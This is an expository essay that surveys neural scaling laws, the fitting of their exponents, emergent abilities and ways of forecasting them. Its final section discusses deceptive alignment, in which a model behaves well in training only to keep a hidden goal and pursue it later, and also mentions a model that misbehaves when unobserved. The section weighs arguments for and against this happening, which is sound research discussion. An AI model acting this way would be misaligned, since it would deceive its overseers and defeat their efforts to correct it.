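Here C is the model size, the amount of data or the compute. L∞ is a floor on the loss, which is above zero for text because nobody can predict every next word with certainty. The loss above this floor shrinks as C grows, and the exponent α determines how fast.

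Suppose the floor is 2, the excess loss is 1 in the smallest run, and α is 0.1. Every tenfold increase in compute then multiplies the excess by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, so the loss falls from 3.00 to 2.79, then 2.63, then 2.50. Halving the excess takes about a thousand times as much compute. If α were 0.3, it would take about ten times as much.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, the excess loss follows a straight line, so researchers can forecast the loss of a large run by extending the line from smaller runs. They can do this without knowing why the line is straight or what determines its slope, just as Kepler's laws gave good forecasts of the planets' positions decades before Newton explained them. But someone who doesn't know why the line is straight can't tell where it will bend, so *From Approximation to Emergence* treats a fitted law as a local empirical model rather than a universal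 theorem.

The floor is easy to get wrong. In the example, a curve with no floor that passes through the first and third losses misses the second by only 0.015. But at a million times the original compute it predicts a loss of 2.02 instead of 2.25, and at ten million times it predicts 1.90, which is impossible. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, note that some published fits leave out the floor. When they fitted the losses of six Pythia language models with and without a floor, the exponents differed by nearly a factor of two.

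### Exponents that theory did not expect

Older theory suggested that errors should shrink much faster than they do. After D tosses of a biased coin, the typical error in an estimate of the bias is proportional to 1/√D, and the squared error to 1/D. Many classical results about learning have the same exponents, 1/2 or 1, depending on how one measures the error. Barkeshli and colleagues show that a program that learns the probabilities of word pairs by counting the pairs has an excess loss proportional to 1/D.

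In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu measured exponents of only about 0.07 to 0.35 on translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, but about 20,000 times as much with an exponent of 0.07. Better architectures reduced the error but didn't seem to change the exponent.

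According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), fitted exponents seem to depend more on the data than on details of the architecture, and current theory explains this only in part. The exponents, and so the size of the gap between theory and measurement, also depend on how one fits the curve. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted a set of language-model losses using a curve with a floor, most of the data exponents lay between 0.3 and 0.6.

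### A fit that misled developers

Training a language model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6ND arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from fitted scaling laws that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.27. By this rule, a developer with a thousand times the compute should use about 155 times as many weights but only 6.5 times as much data.

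Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that both should grow at about the same rate, so each should increase roughly 32-fold. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained with about the same compute on much less data.

Hoffmann's team described the loss with the formula

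L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where E is the floor and the other two terms are the costs of having too few weights and too little data. When Barkeshli and colleagues refitted this formula to the Chinchilla data, they got E = 1.82, A = 478, B = 2,144, α = 0.347 and β = 0.367. It gives a loss of 1.97 for 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens. A model four times as large, trained on a quarter of the data, would use the same compute and have a loss of 1.99. The difference looks small, but it is about 12 per cent of the excess above the floor.

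Much of the disagreement between the two teams seems to come from how they counted weights. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, which make up a large share of a small model and a small share of a large one. Barkeshli and colleagues reproduced both results with the same set of two-layer transformers. Leaving out the embeddings gave an exponent for model size of 0.74, close to Kaplan's figure, while including them made the best model size and amount of data grow at nearly the same rate. Other researchers have also blamed the learning-rate schedules. Either way, the curve fitted the small models well, so more careful curve-fitting would not have revealed the mistake.

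The corrected law is also unsettled. Hoffmann's team reported a data exponent of 0.28, but a later team that reconstructed the measurements from the published graphs got 0.37. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the fitted values also depend on the range of runs included. The formula's squared error on runs held back from the fit was nearly twice that of a small neural network trained to predict the losses.

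### Forecasting the loss of GPT-4

In the best-known success of extrapolation, described in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on a collection of the company's own code. It fitted a power law with a floor to smaller models trained by the same method, each with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any results from that run, and the actual loss was very close to it.

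This was a real forecast, unlike many results in deep learning theory. But it is a single case that the developer chose to publish, and outsiders can't repeat the calculation because the report omits the model's size and compute. The forecast also depended on keeping the training method the same, since a scaling law fitted to one method gives no reason to expect the same numbers from another.

Meta reported in 2024 how it chose the size of Llama 3. It fitted the best division of compute between model size and training data on runs of up to 10²² operations, then extrapolated to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, 3,800 times as many. The optimum under this law was about 402 billion weights and 16.55 trillion tokens, and Meta trained a model with 405 billion weights. This shows how much developers rely on such laws, but it is weaker evidence that the laws are accurate, because Meta would have had to train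 several models at that scale to check whether another size would have been better.

### What could determine the exponent

A theory of the exponent might show developers how to improve it, but the proposed explanations disagree about what determines its value.

Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan suggested in 2020 that the exponent depends on the dimension of the data. Photographs of a face have thousands of pixels, but they may vary mainly in a few ways, such as pose and lighting. Suppose the inputs vary in d independent ways and a network with N weights divides this d-dimensional space into about N pieces, with a simple linear function on each. Halving the width of the pieces takes 2^d times as many pieces. It also divides the error by 4 and the squared error by 16, so the exponent is 4/d. That is 0.5 for 8 dimensions and 0.1 for 40. The explanation is harder to apply to language because,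 as Barkeshli and colleagues note, sequences of separate tokens don't obviously form a smooth space.

Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a network learns many separate skills, starting with the ones it needs most often. Suppose the kth most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/k^1.5. A network that has learned the first n skills fails on the rest, whose combined frequency is roughly proportional to 1/√n. If the number of learned skills grows in proportion to the number of weights, the scaling exponent is 0.5. The loss can then fall smoothly even if the network learns each skill suddenly. But predicting the exponent for a real model would require a list of its skills and their frequencies, and there is no agreed way to make one.

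Word frequencies are easier to measure. They roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) uses such frequencies to derive how the loss of a toy language model depends on its width and vocabulary. The predicted curves closely matched experiments on two collections of real text. However, the model predicts each token from only the one before it, and its embeddings are random and fixed.

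Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore gave an explanation in 2025 that barely depends on the data. Language models represent far more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another. This is called superposition, and the tiny network with the pentagon and hexagon solutions also displayed it. Two random directions in a space of m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m. Doubling the width m therefore halves the interference, and the loss from interference is proportional to 1/m regardless of how often each feature occurs.

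Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combine this with two other results:

L = L₀ + c₁/τ^(1/3) + c₂/m + c₃/ℓ

Here τ is the training time, measured as the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and ℓ is the number of layers. The exponent of 1/3 comes from how the gradients of the softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, fade as the model becomes confident. The last term arises because the layers do similar work, so their errors partly average out.

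A transformer of width m and depth ℓ has roughly 12m²ℓ weights. Doubling both the width and the depth gives eight times as many weights and halves both terms, so the exponent for model size is 1/3. According to Liu and Gore, different data or architectures should change only the coefficients c₁, c₂ and c₃, as long as the mechanisms stay the same. They have to measure these coefficients on trained models, so even if they are right, they can derive the slope of the curve but not the loss.

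Their evidence is strongest for training time. When they let the exponent vary for four Pythia models, the fits gave 0.31 to 0.37. But most of their graphs fix the exponents in advance and adjust only the coefficients, which makes it easier to get a good match. They acknowledge that the Pythia models cover too narrow a range of sizes to test the other two exponents well, though data from two other model families fit those exponents.

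### Power laws from data that contain none

Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data have to contain a power law. They made a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by about 50,000 links, then generated sequences by starting at one point and repeatedly following a random link. Each point stands for a word, and the task is to predict the next one. All the points have similar numbers of links, so neither the frequencies of the points nor the frequencies of the steps between them follow a power law.

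The losses of two-layer transformers still followed power laws, which fitted the results much better than exponential curves, with about a seventh of the squared error for model size and a twenty-fourth for data. The average exponent was about 1.03 for model size and 0.75 for data. Counting the steps would give a data exponent of 1, so the transformers improved more slowly with data than a table of counts would, and no theory predicted how much more slowly.

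These experiments refute the claim that a power law in the loss must come from one in the data. They don't show that the data are irrelevant to the exponent. When the team moved from random links towards real language, the exponents changed:

| Training data | Exponent for model size | Exponent for data |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
| Sequences generated from word-pair frequencies | 0.98 | 0.55 |
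| Text generated by a one-layer transformer | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text generated by a two-layer transformer | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Ordinary web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

All of these models used muP. In another experiment on ordinary text, which used the standard scheme and a different batch size and text length, the exponent for model size was only 0.35. So the exponent may depend on the training method as well as the data. Barkeshli and colleagues even suggest that the power law for model size might disappear if each size were trained with the best possible method for that size, because small models often fail to learn functions that they could represent.

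These results are hard to reconcile with exponents that never change. Liu and Gore could reply that their theory applies only to large, well-trained models that make confident predictions, and that two-layer transformers may not qualify. But the theory would then need a clear criterion for determining in advance which models qualify.

### An exponent calculated from text

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) predicted the data-scaling exponent from two measurable properties of text, using a four-step derivation.

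Words close together in a text are more strongly related than words far apart. For each distance n, the team compared how often each pair of tokens occurred n places apart with how often it would do so by chance. The strength of the strongest pattern in the resulting table was proportional to n^(−β).

A network has to detect these patterns in a limited amount of text. As with the coin, the random error after P tokens is proportional to 1/√P. The pattern at distance n is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than this error, apart from a constant. The greatest distance at which the network can use earlier words is therefore

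n* ∝ P^(1/(2β))

More context makes the next token easier to predict. For an ideal predictor given the last n tokens, the gap between the remaining uncertainty and its lower limit shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ).

Finally, suppose a network quickly learns to make good use of any context that it can use at all. Its excess loss is then the uncertainty that remains at distance n*. Replacing n with n* gives

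excess loss ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

The team tested this on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, and WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For TinyStories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so doubling the usable context takes about 3.4 times as much text and reduces the excess loss by about 20 per cent.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, how fast correlations fade | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
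| γ, how fast uncertainty falls | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Fitted to the five smallest datasets | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Fitted to all the datasets used | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

The agreement is good, though on TinyStories the fitted exponent falls as the fit includes larger datasets. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the prediction to fail once the usable context approaches the longest text the network can process at once.

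They also ran a more demanding test. The theory implies that the loss for predictions from 5 tokens of context and the loss for predictions from 50 should follow the same curve, once one divides the amount of data by n^(2β) and multiplies the loss by n^γ. The curves for many context lengths did coincide. The exception was a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best when β was about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The formula would then give an exponent of 0.25, but an exponent of 0.185 still fitted the model's overall loss. The team has no explanation for this.

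### Whether this is a first-principles prediction

The abstract claims a prediction "from first principles without any free parameters", and nobody adjusted γ or β to get the right final exponent. The team obtained β by counting pairs of tokens, but they couldn't obtain γ by counting because there are too many possible contexts. Their vocabulary of 8,192 tokens allows about 550 billion sequences of just three tokens.

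They therefore estimated γ from trained language models, by measuring how the loss of the model with the most training data fell as the context got longer. This isn't circular, because γ describes how a single model's loss depends on context, whereas the exponent describes how loss changes across models trained on different amounts of data. They also got consistent values from different architectures, including a method that looks up matching passages instead of training a network, which is good evidence that γ is a property of the text.

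Still, the model that supplied γ is one of the models whose losses the theory is meant to predict, so by a strict standard the prediction is partly fitted. It also saves no training over the tested range, because measuring γ first required training on the largest dataset. Both problems seem avoidable. Earlier researchers had used compression programs to estimate a similar exponent of 0.23 for other texts, and someone could measure γ on a moderate amount of text and use it to forecast much larger runs.

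The choice of range also matters because correlations on WikiText fade at one rate over short distances and another over long ones. The team used distances up to 32 tokens. Their central estimate of γ for WikiText comes from only three points, the ones where the loss had clearly settled.

The assumption of fast learning is more fundamental. If a network learns to use its available context slowly, with an excess loss that shrinks as P^(−δ), the exponent is the smaller of δ and γ/(2β). Cagnetta and colleagues checked contexts of up to 12 tokens on TinyStories and found that learning was fast enough. They expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for kernel methods, including infinitely wide networks in the lazy limit. So the architecture affects the exponent, and nobody has derived fast learning from the transformer's design. On some artificial languages, convolutional networks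 do better than the formula allows.

The theory also covers only training that is limited by the amount of data. The team made sure that larger models would not have done better, and even their GPT-2-style models for WikiText had at most 600 million weights. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at a time, whereas the usable context in these experiments was a few tens of tokens. Like Liu and Gore, the team derived an exponent but not the coefficient or the floor, so a developer couldn't forecast a loss from the formula alone.

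### Two incompatible exponents

Liu and Gore expect an exponent of about 1/3 for data, far above the 0.14 and 0.19 that Cagnetta and colleagues predicted and measured. They suggest that both may be right because the exponent depends on the data early in training, when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens, and on the softmax later, when the model concentrates its probability on a few.

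The floor may also explain some of the difference. Cagnetta and colleagues fitted their learning-curve exponents without subtracting a floor from the loss, and Barkeshli and colleagues warn that this can make an exponent less than half as large as it should be. The same omission would lower γ, so the prediction and the measurement could both be too low and still agree.

If the usable context depends on how much text a network has seen, developers need new text to keep improving their models. But Liu and Gore think that training is limited mainly by the number of steps, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, training on it again might work almost as well as adding new text. Existing theory offers little help in deciding between these two accounts, since *High-Dimensional Statistics* lists training on repeated data among the problems that still urgently need a theory.

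Simon and colleagues cite the work on TinyStories and WikiText as progress, but conclude that no framework can yet robustly predict the exponents across realistic settings. They also say that the measured exponents don't look like simple fractions, which counts against a universal 1/3 unless the differences come from the fitting. They consider the decisive test of a theory to be whether it can predict the exponents quantitatively from first principles. So far, Cagnetta and colleagues have passed this test only for small models and two collections of text, and Liu and Gore have compared their exponents only with models that others had already trained.

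## Capabilities that were not foreseen

A developer who could forecast a language model's loss exactly would still not know whether the model could do long addition or write working programs. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected cases of abilities that seemed to appear without warning. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they conclude that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from smaller models' results.

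GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a test of three-digit sums and similar arithmetic until they reached 13 billion weights, when the score jumped. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion weights for the same jump. The threshold therefore depends on the model as well as the ability, and Wei and colleagues expect that better training data could lower it.

### Sudden, unpredicted and unpredictable

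An ability can appear suddenly even if someone predicted it, and an ability that nobody predicted may still have been predictable. People often confuse being sudden, unpredicted and unpredictable.

Some sudden changes can be predicted. Saxe and colleagues' formula gives the step at which a deep linear network suddenly learns a pattern, and singular learning theory predicted the Bayesian switch from pentagon to hexagon.

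A failure to predict something also doesn't show that prediction was impossible. Word2vec could complete analogies in 2013, twelve years before Karkada and colleagues derived this ability from word counts. Anyone could have made those counts in 2013.

Sometimes experts make a prediction and get it wrong. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested trying a model that reads text in both directions. According to Wei and colleagues, Google's PaLM later beat chance without such a redesign, when it was scaled to 540 billion weights.

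To show that nobody could have predicted an ability, one would need an argument that the only way to discover it was to train the model and test it, such as a proof of computational irreducibility. Nobody has given such an argument for any capability of a language model.

### When the metric makes the jump

The following year, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

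| Accuracy per token | Wrong tokens per answer, on average | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first two rows the model eliminates three of its five errors, but the score barely changes. Between the second and fourth rows it eliminates only one and a half more, but the score rises from 11 to 60 per cent. Someone who looked only at the last column would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

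Small tests make the jump look even sharper. A model that gets each token right half the time gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand entirely right, so on a test of 100 such questions it will score zero about nine times in ten. Researchers may then report that it lacks the ability.

Schaeffer and colleagues' simple theory assumes that errors within an answer are independent. They acknowledge that real errors are not, but GPT-3 models behaved much as the theory predicts. On two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, the share of entirely correct answers jumped as the models got larger. When the team scored the same outputs by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was gradual. With more test questions, the team could detect that even the smallest models did better than chance.

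They also examined published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks. Over 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two all-or-nothing metrics. One checks whether the answer matches the target exactly, and the other checks whether the model gives the highest probability to the correct option in a multiple-choice question. This figure would be weaker evidence if researchers scored most of the tasks in these ways anyway. Stronger evidence comes from the LaMDA models, whose jumps disappeared when the team rescored them on the same tasks by how much probability they gave the correct option. The team also produced "emergent" abilities in small image networks by choosing a strict enough metric.

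### Why a smoother metric does not settle the matter

One reply is that people often care whether the whole answer is right. A program with one wrong token in twenty usually won't run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) points out that the metric policymakers care about most may be discontinuous. A model that goes from writing almost no working programs to writing many has become more useful, even if its accuracy per token improved smoothly.

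Schaeffer and colleagues could accept this and still say that the jump was predictable. A forecaster who knew the accuracy per token of several small models could extend that curve and raise the result to the tenth power. But the forecaster has to identify the smooth quantity beforehand. After a jump, researchers can try many metrics until one gives a smooth curve, but that is no evidence that anyone could have used it to forecast the jump.

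Wei and colleagues had looked at a smooth quantity, the loss on the correct answers. On six of the BIG-Bench tasks, it fell as models grew, even among small models whose scores were still close to guessing. But they couldn't use this to predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the right option has to become more probable than every wrong one, so a forecaster must also know how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

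Some jumps in performance remain under smooth metrics. Snell and colleagues found them on two standard tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA, when they measured the probability of the right answer. So the choice of metric explains many of the early examples, perhaps most, but not all.

### Forecasts for particular tasks

The best-known forecast of a capability is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which also forecast the model's loss. The capability forecast concerned HumanEval, a set of programming problems. A model's pass rate on a problem is how often the program it writes works. OpenAI found that the average of −log(pass rate) fell approximately as a power law in compute. Suppose that multiplying compute by some factor raises the pass rate on a typical problem from 1 to 10 per cent, which halves −log(pass rate) from 4.6 to 2.3. Multiplying compute by the same factor again should halve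 it to 1.15, a pass rate of 32 per cent.

OpenAI fitted this law to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and registered its predictions before training finished. It divided the problems into six groups by difficulty. The published graph shows a very accurate prediction for the third-easiest group. OpenAI reports that its predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

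This was a real forecast over a large range of compute, but it left out the 15 hardest problems. The method uses the logarithm of the pass rate, which is undefined at zero, so every model must solve every problem at least occasionally. It therefore can't be used for abilities that smaller models seem to lack completely, which are the ones people call emergent.

The same report describes a trend that reversed on Hindsight Neglect, a task that tests whether a model can recognise that a bet was good, given the odds, even though it lost. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did better, which extrapolating from the earlier results would not have predicted. OpenAI acknowledged that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

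Snell and colleagues tried to forecast abilities before they appear. They found that fine-tuning a model on examples of a task makes the jump happen in weaker models, and that more examples move it further. They described a model's score as

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

where L is the model's loss on general text. The score stays at the guessing level B until the loss falls below E, and then rises at a rate A. To describe how the threshold E depends on the number D of fine-tuning examples, they used

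E = k(log D)^α + C

and fitted all the constants to models that could not yet do the task without fine-tuning. They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

On four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss, and often much closer. An error of 0.1 isn't negligible, because on the illustrative curve in the section on scaling laws, reducing the loss from 3.0 to 2.9 takes about three times as much compute. In the best cases, the method predicted a jump using models with a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. This range is much shorter than OpenAI's factor of a thousand, but the problem was harder. The researchers also knew beforehand that larger models could do these tasks, and they had training examples for each one.

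### How often the curves are regular

Successful forecasts are more likely to be published than failures, so it helps to look at a whole set of tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. It counted a task as predictable if performance closely followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 tasks (39 per cent) met this criterion. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, varied erratically or showed no trend.

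Jumps were only one of these patterns, so 61 per cent is not the share of abilities that are emergent. The share also depends on how researchers run the experiment. Performance on one test of common sense rose and fell in the original study but followed a clean curve in another, which used a different number of answer choices. A reading test seemed to have no trend in the second study only because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses. Measuring the loss on computer code instead of web text reversed which of two training datasets looked better for a task. Lourie and colleagues accept that better techniques may make the curves more reliable, so the 39 per cent reflects the practice of the time and could rise.

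In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) had more success estimating the score that only the best 2 per cent of models with a given amount of compute exceed, rather than the score of a single model. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and tested it on models from the next. On four of six tests, the share of newer models below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept exceeding the boundary.

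These are forecasts over time rather than over size, because the team tested each boundary only within the range of compute used to fit it. The main periods were also only about three months long. Any such boundary describes the training methods in use when the data were collected, so developers who find a better method can exceed it with the same compute, as the result for mathematics shows.

### Jumps that depend on the seed

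Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one training run for each model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) used 200 random seeds for each size, training small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers.

At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers fairly well and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. But the most common result jumped from failure to success, and a researcher who trains only one model of each size will usually see something close to that result.

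For example, suppose that five model sizes have a 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent chance of acquiring an ability. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 57 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. The developer might describe the size where this happens as the one at which the ability emerges, though the jump could have come at any of four places. There is also a 41 per cent chance that a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded, which would look like an ability that got worse with scale. In both cases, the underlying probability rises steadily, by 20 points from each size to the next.

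There was still a real threshold, since models with only one layer never learned to add the longer numbers, whatever their width, and highly successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. But this was well below the size at which most runs succeeded. So when a developer reports that an ability needs a certain number of weights, that may be the size at which success becomes likely, and smaller models may sometimes have the ability too.

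The choice of metric does not easily explain these results. When Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a smooth measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer, the models still fell into two groups. A smooth curve of averages can therefore hide the fact that each model either has the ability or lacks it.

The evidence from language models is weaker because every run started from a model that was already trained. The team took a model with half a billion weights, replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights, and trained it further with 80 different seeds. The training data were mostly news, with 10 per cent multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Some versions scored close to zero on MMLU, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached about that level or higher with every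 seed. The versions that scored close to zero had mostly failed to learn the answer format, so the results are weak evidence about knowledge or reasoning.

In a third experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fitted two different grammatical rules. Three-layer models scored around 70 per cent on sentences that distinguished the rules. Most six-layer models scored 100 per cent, but some scored 0 because they consistently applied the wrong rule. The larger models were more systematic, but they did not all learn the same rule, much like the 100 versions of BERT that McCoy and colleagues trained.

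This also limits what one can infer from the loss. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on a 2025 finding that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities whenever they have the same loss, whatever their size or architecture. If that were exactly true, a developer could forecast a model's loss and look up what other models with that loss can do, provided some model had already reached it. Lourie, Cho and colleagues accept that the capabilities may otherwise be hard to know in advance. Zhao and colleagues also found that the training losses of 80 runs formed a single group, while the same runs' MMLU scores did not. The rule may therefore hold for averages over seeds but fail for individual runs near a threshold.

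### Forecasting a jump while training is under way

Seeds also affect when an ability appears. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied the same 50 language models as van der Wal and colleagues, with ten seeds for each size. In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes succeeded, but only some of the smaller models did. Larger models also tended to succeed earlier, though the timing varied from seed to seed.

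When a model learned the task, its probability for the right answer jumped between one saved version and the next. At the same time, some of its attention heads began to attend to the relevant earlier tokens. The team copied the attention patterns of the 16 most important heads into the version saved just before the jump, which recovered most of the improvement. So the earlier version could already do much of the rest of the task, but its heads did not yet attend to the right tokens. The evidence is narrow, though, because each task in the main experiments was a single prompt.

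If researchers know which parts an ability needs, they can watch for the first ones to appear. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tried this with the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. In 30 small transformers that differed only in their seeds, the circuit began to work between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The head that attends to the previous token formed about 975 steps earlier, and its timing predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The training loss gave an equally good ranking, but only about 50 steps ahead.

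Howe then tested the rule, unchanged, on new runs. Its 300-step forecast interval contained the step at which the ability appeared in all 10 runs of a wider model and in 9 of 10 runs on a different artificial language. But halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the warning sign and the ability. Howe changed the rule to predict that the ability arrives at about 1.19 times the step at which the warning sign appears, instead of after a fixed delay, and the new rule succeeded in all five further runs.

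The warning sign can also give false alarms. It appeared in all ten runs that Howe had designed so that the ability could not develop, in an artificial language where attending to the previous token was useful for other reasons. Combining the sign with a measure of early progress on the task removed these false alarms. The study is a preprint by one researcher, about two-layer models and an ability whose mechanism was already well known. But unlike most work on emergence, it tests forecasts using a rule fixed in advance and includes runs in which the ability never develops.

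### Who made no forecast

Nearly all these forecasts are extrapolations. OpenAI extended a curve from smaller models, Snell and colleagues extended one from fine-tuned models, and Howe extended one from the early part of a training run. When such a curve bends or jumps, the extrapolation fails, but that is no evidence that a derivation from the architecture, data and learning rule would also have failed. Accurate extrapolations likewise don't count as successes for first-principles theory.

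The record counts against first-principles theory only because the theory made no forecast. Nobody derived the size at which language models would begin to add four-digit numbers, or the share of random seeds that would succeed at a given size. That share is an average over many runs, so it is the kind of coarse-grained quantity Simon and colleagues want a theory to predict.

Theory may come closest to predicting a capability in an artificial task that Baherwani and colleagues used to study attention. The model receives a row of 0s and 1s and must work out a second row, in which each entry depends on whether a fixed selection of entries in the first contains an odd or even number of 1s. Abbe and Sandon proved that such parity functions are hard to learn when there are many possible selections. With 32 entries, the transformers learned the task when the selections were very small or very large,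 but not when they were in between. The theorem would lead one to expect this pattern, because there are 4,960 ways to select 3 entries out of 32 and 32 ways to select 31, but about 600 million ways to select 16. But the team found the pattern by experiment, and nobody has calculated where the boundary between success and failure should lie.

Every method described here also starts with a task that somebody has already thought of. Wei and colleagues note that developers don't train models specifically for most of the tasks people try in prompts, and that we probably don't know everything existing models can do. A new model may also have abilities that nobody has written a test for, so forecasting scores on known tests is only part of the problem.

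## Predicting a model's goals and dispositions by reasoning

Two models with the same capabilities can use them very differently. Both might be able to write a computer virus, but one always refuses to, while the other complies whenever nobody seems to be checking. Developers can't test every situation beforehand, so people who want to know how future models will behave often reason from how training works to what goals it will produce. They mostly do this in words, without calculations, and they have reached opposite conclusions from the same learning rule.

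### Deceptive alignment

A model is deceptively aligned if it has some other goal and behaves well in training only so that training won't change that goal and it can pursue it later. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that this is the default outcome of machine learning.

During training, a deceptively aligned model behaves just like an honest one, so both get the same loss. Which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that lead it to one solution when several fit the data equally well. Hubinger says that researchers understand these biases poorly, so he makes his case under two different assumptions. The first is that training runs can end at very different models depending on the path they take, as the 100 versions of BERT did. The second is that all runs end at roughly the simplest model that fits the data,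 which is how he interprets grokking. He leans slightly towards the second.

On the first assumption, a model begins with proxies, rough goals that usually coincide with the intended one. In the video game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the right-hand edge of the level, and the model learned to go right instead of to get the coin. Improving a fairly good proxy brings smaller and smaller gains, while learning about the world keeps improving the model's performance. Hubinger therefore expects a model to learn that it is in training before its proxies are perfect.

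Gradient descent could then replace the proxies with a pointer to the model's own understanding of what its developers want, but the pointer has to be exactly right. For example, "Do what Bob, the head of the company, says" and "do what someone types into this computer" usually call for the same behaviour, and correcting the difference takes more small steps than making the model deceptive. Once a model that understands its training has any long-term goal, it has a reason to do as well as it can on every training task.

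On the second assumption, Hubinger argues that deceptive models are simpler than honest ones, because almost any long-term goal can lead a model to deceive, whereas an honest model needs a particular goal. He accepts that a bias towards fast computation would favour honest models, since a deceptive model also has to work out that it should act like an honest one.

The opposing argument is that the probability of deceptive alignment is below 1 per cent. One reason given is that gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that help immediately. A slightly longer-term goal doesn't help a model that is unaware of its training, and awareness of training doesn't make a model deceptive if it has no long-term goal, so neither should develop for the sake of the other. Another reason is that language models learn what instructions and ethical norms are from ordinary text, long before anyone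 trains them to pursue long-term goals. Fine-tuning then only has to connect the model's behaviour to concepts it already has.

The point about immediate help is weaker than it looks. In Saxe and colleagues' deep linear networks, a pair of tiny, equal weights grows exponentially even though neither is any use without the other. Suppose that each weight also has a cost, which pulls it back towards zero at a rate c. While the weights are small,

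da/dt ∝ (s − c)a

where a is the size of either weight and s is the strength of the pattern that they learn. The pair takes over if s is greater than c and dies out if it is smaller. Defenders of the 1 per cent estimate do say that longer-term goals would have a cost, because they would compete with the immediate task. But the outcome depends on which of two numbers is larger, and nobody has measured anything like s or c for long-term goals and awareness of training.

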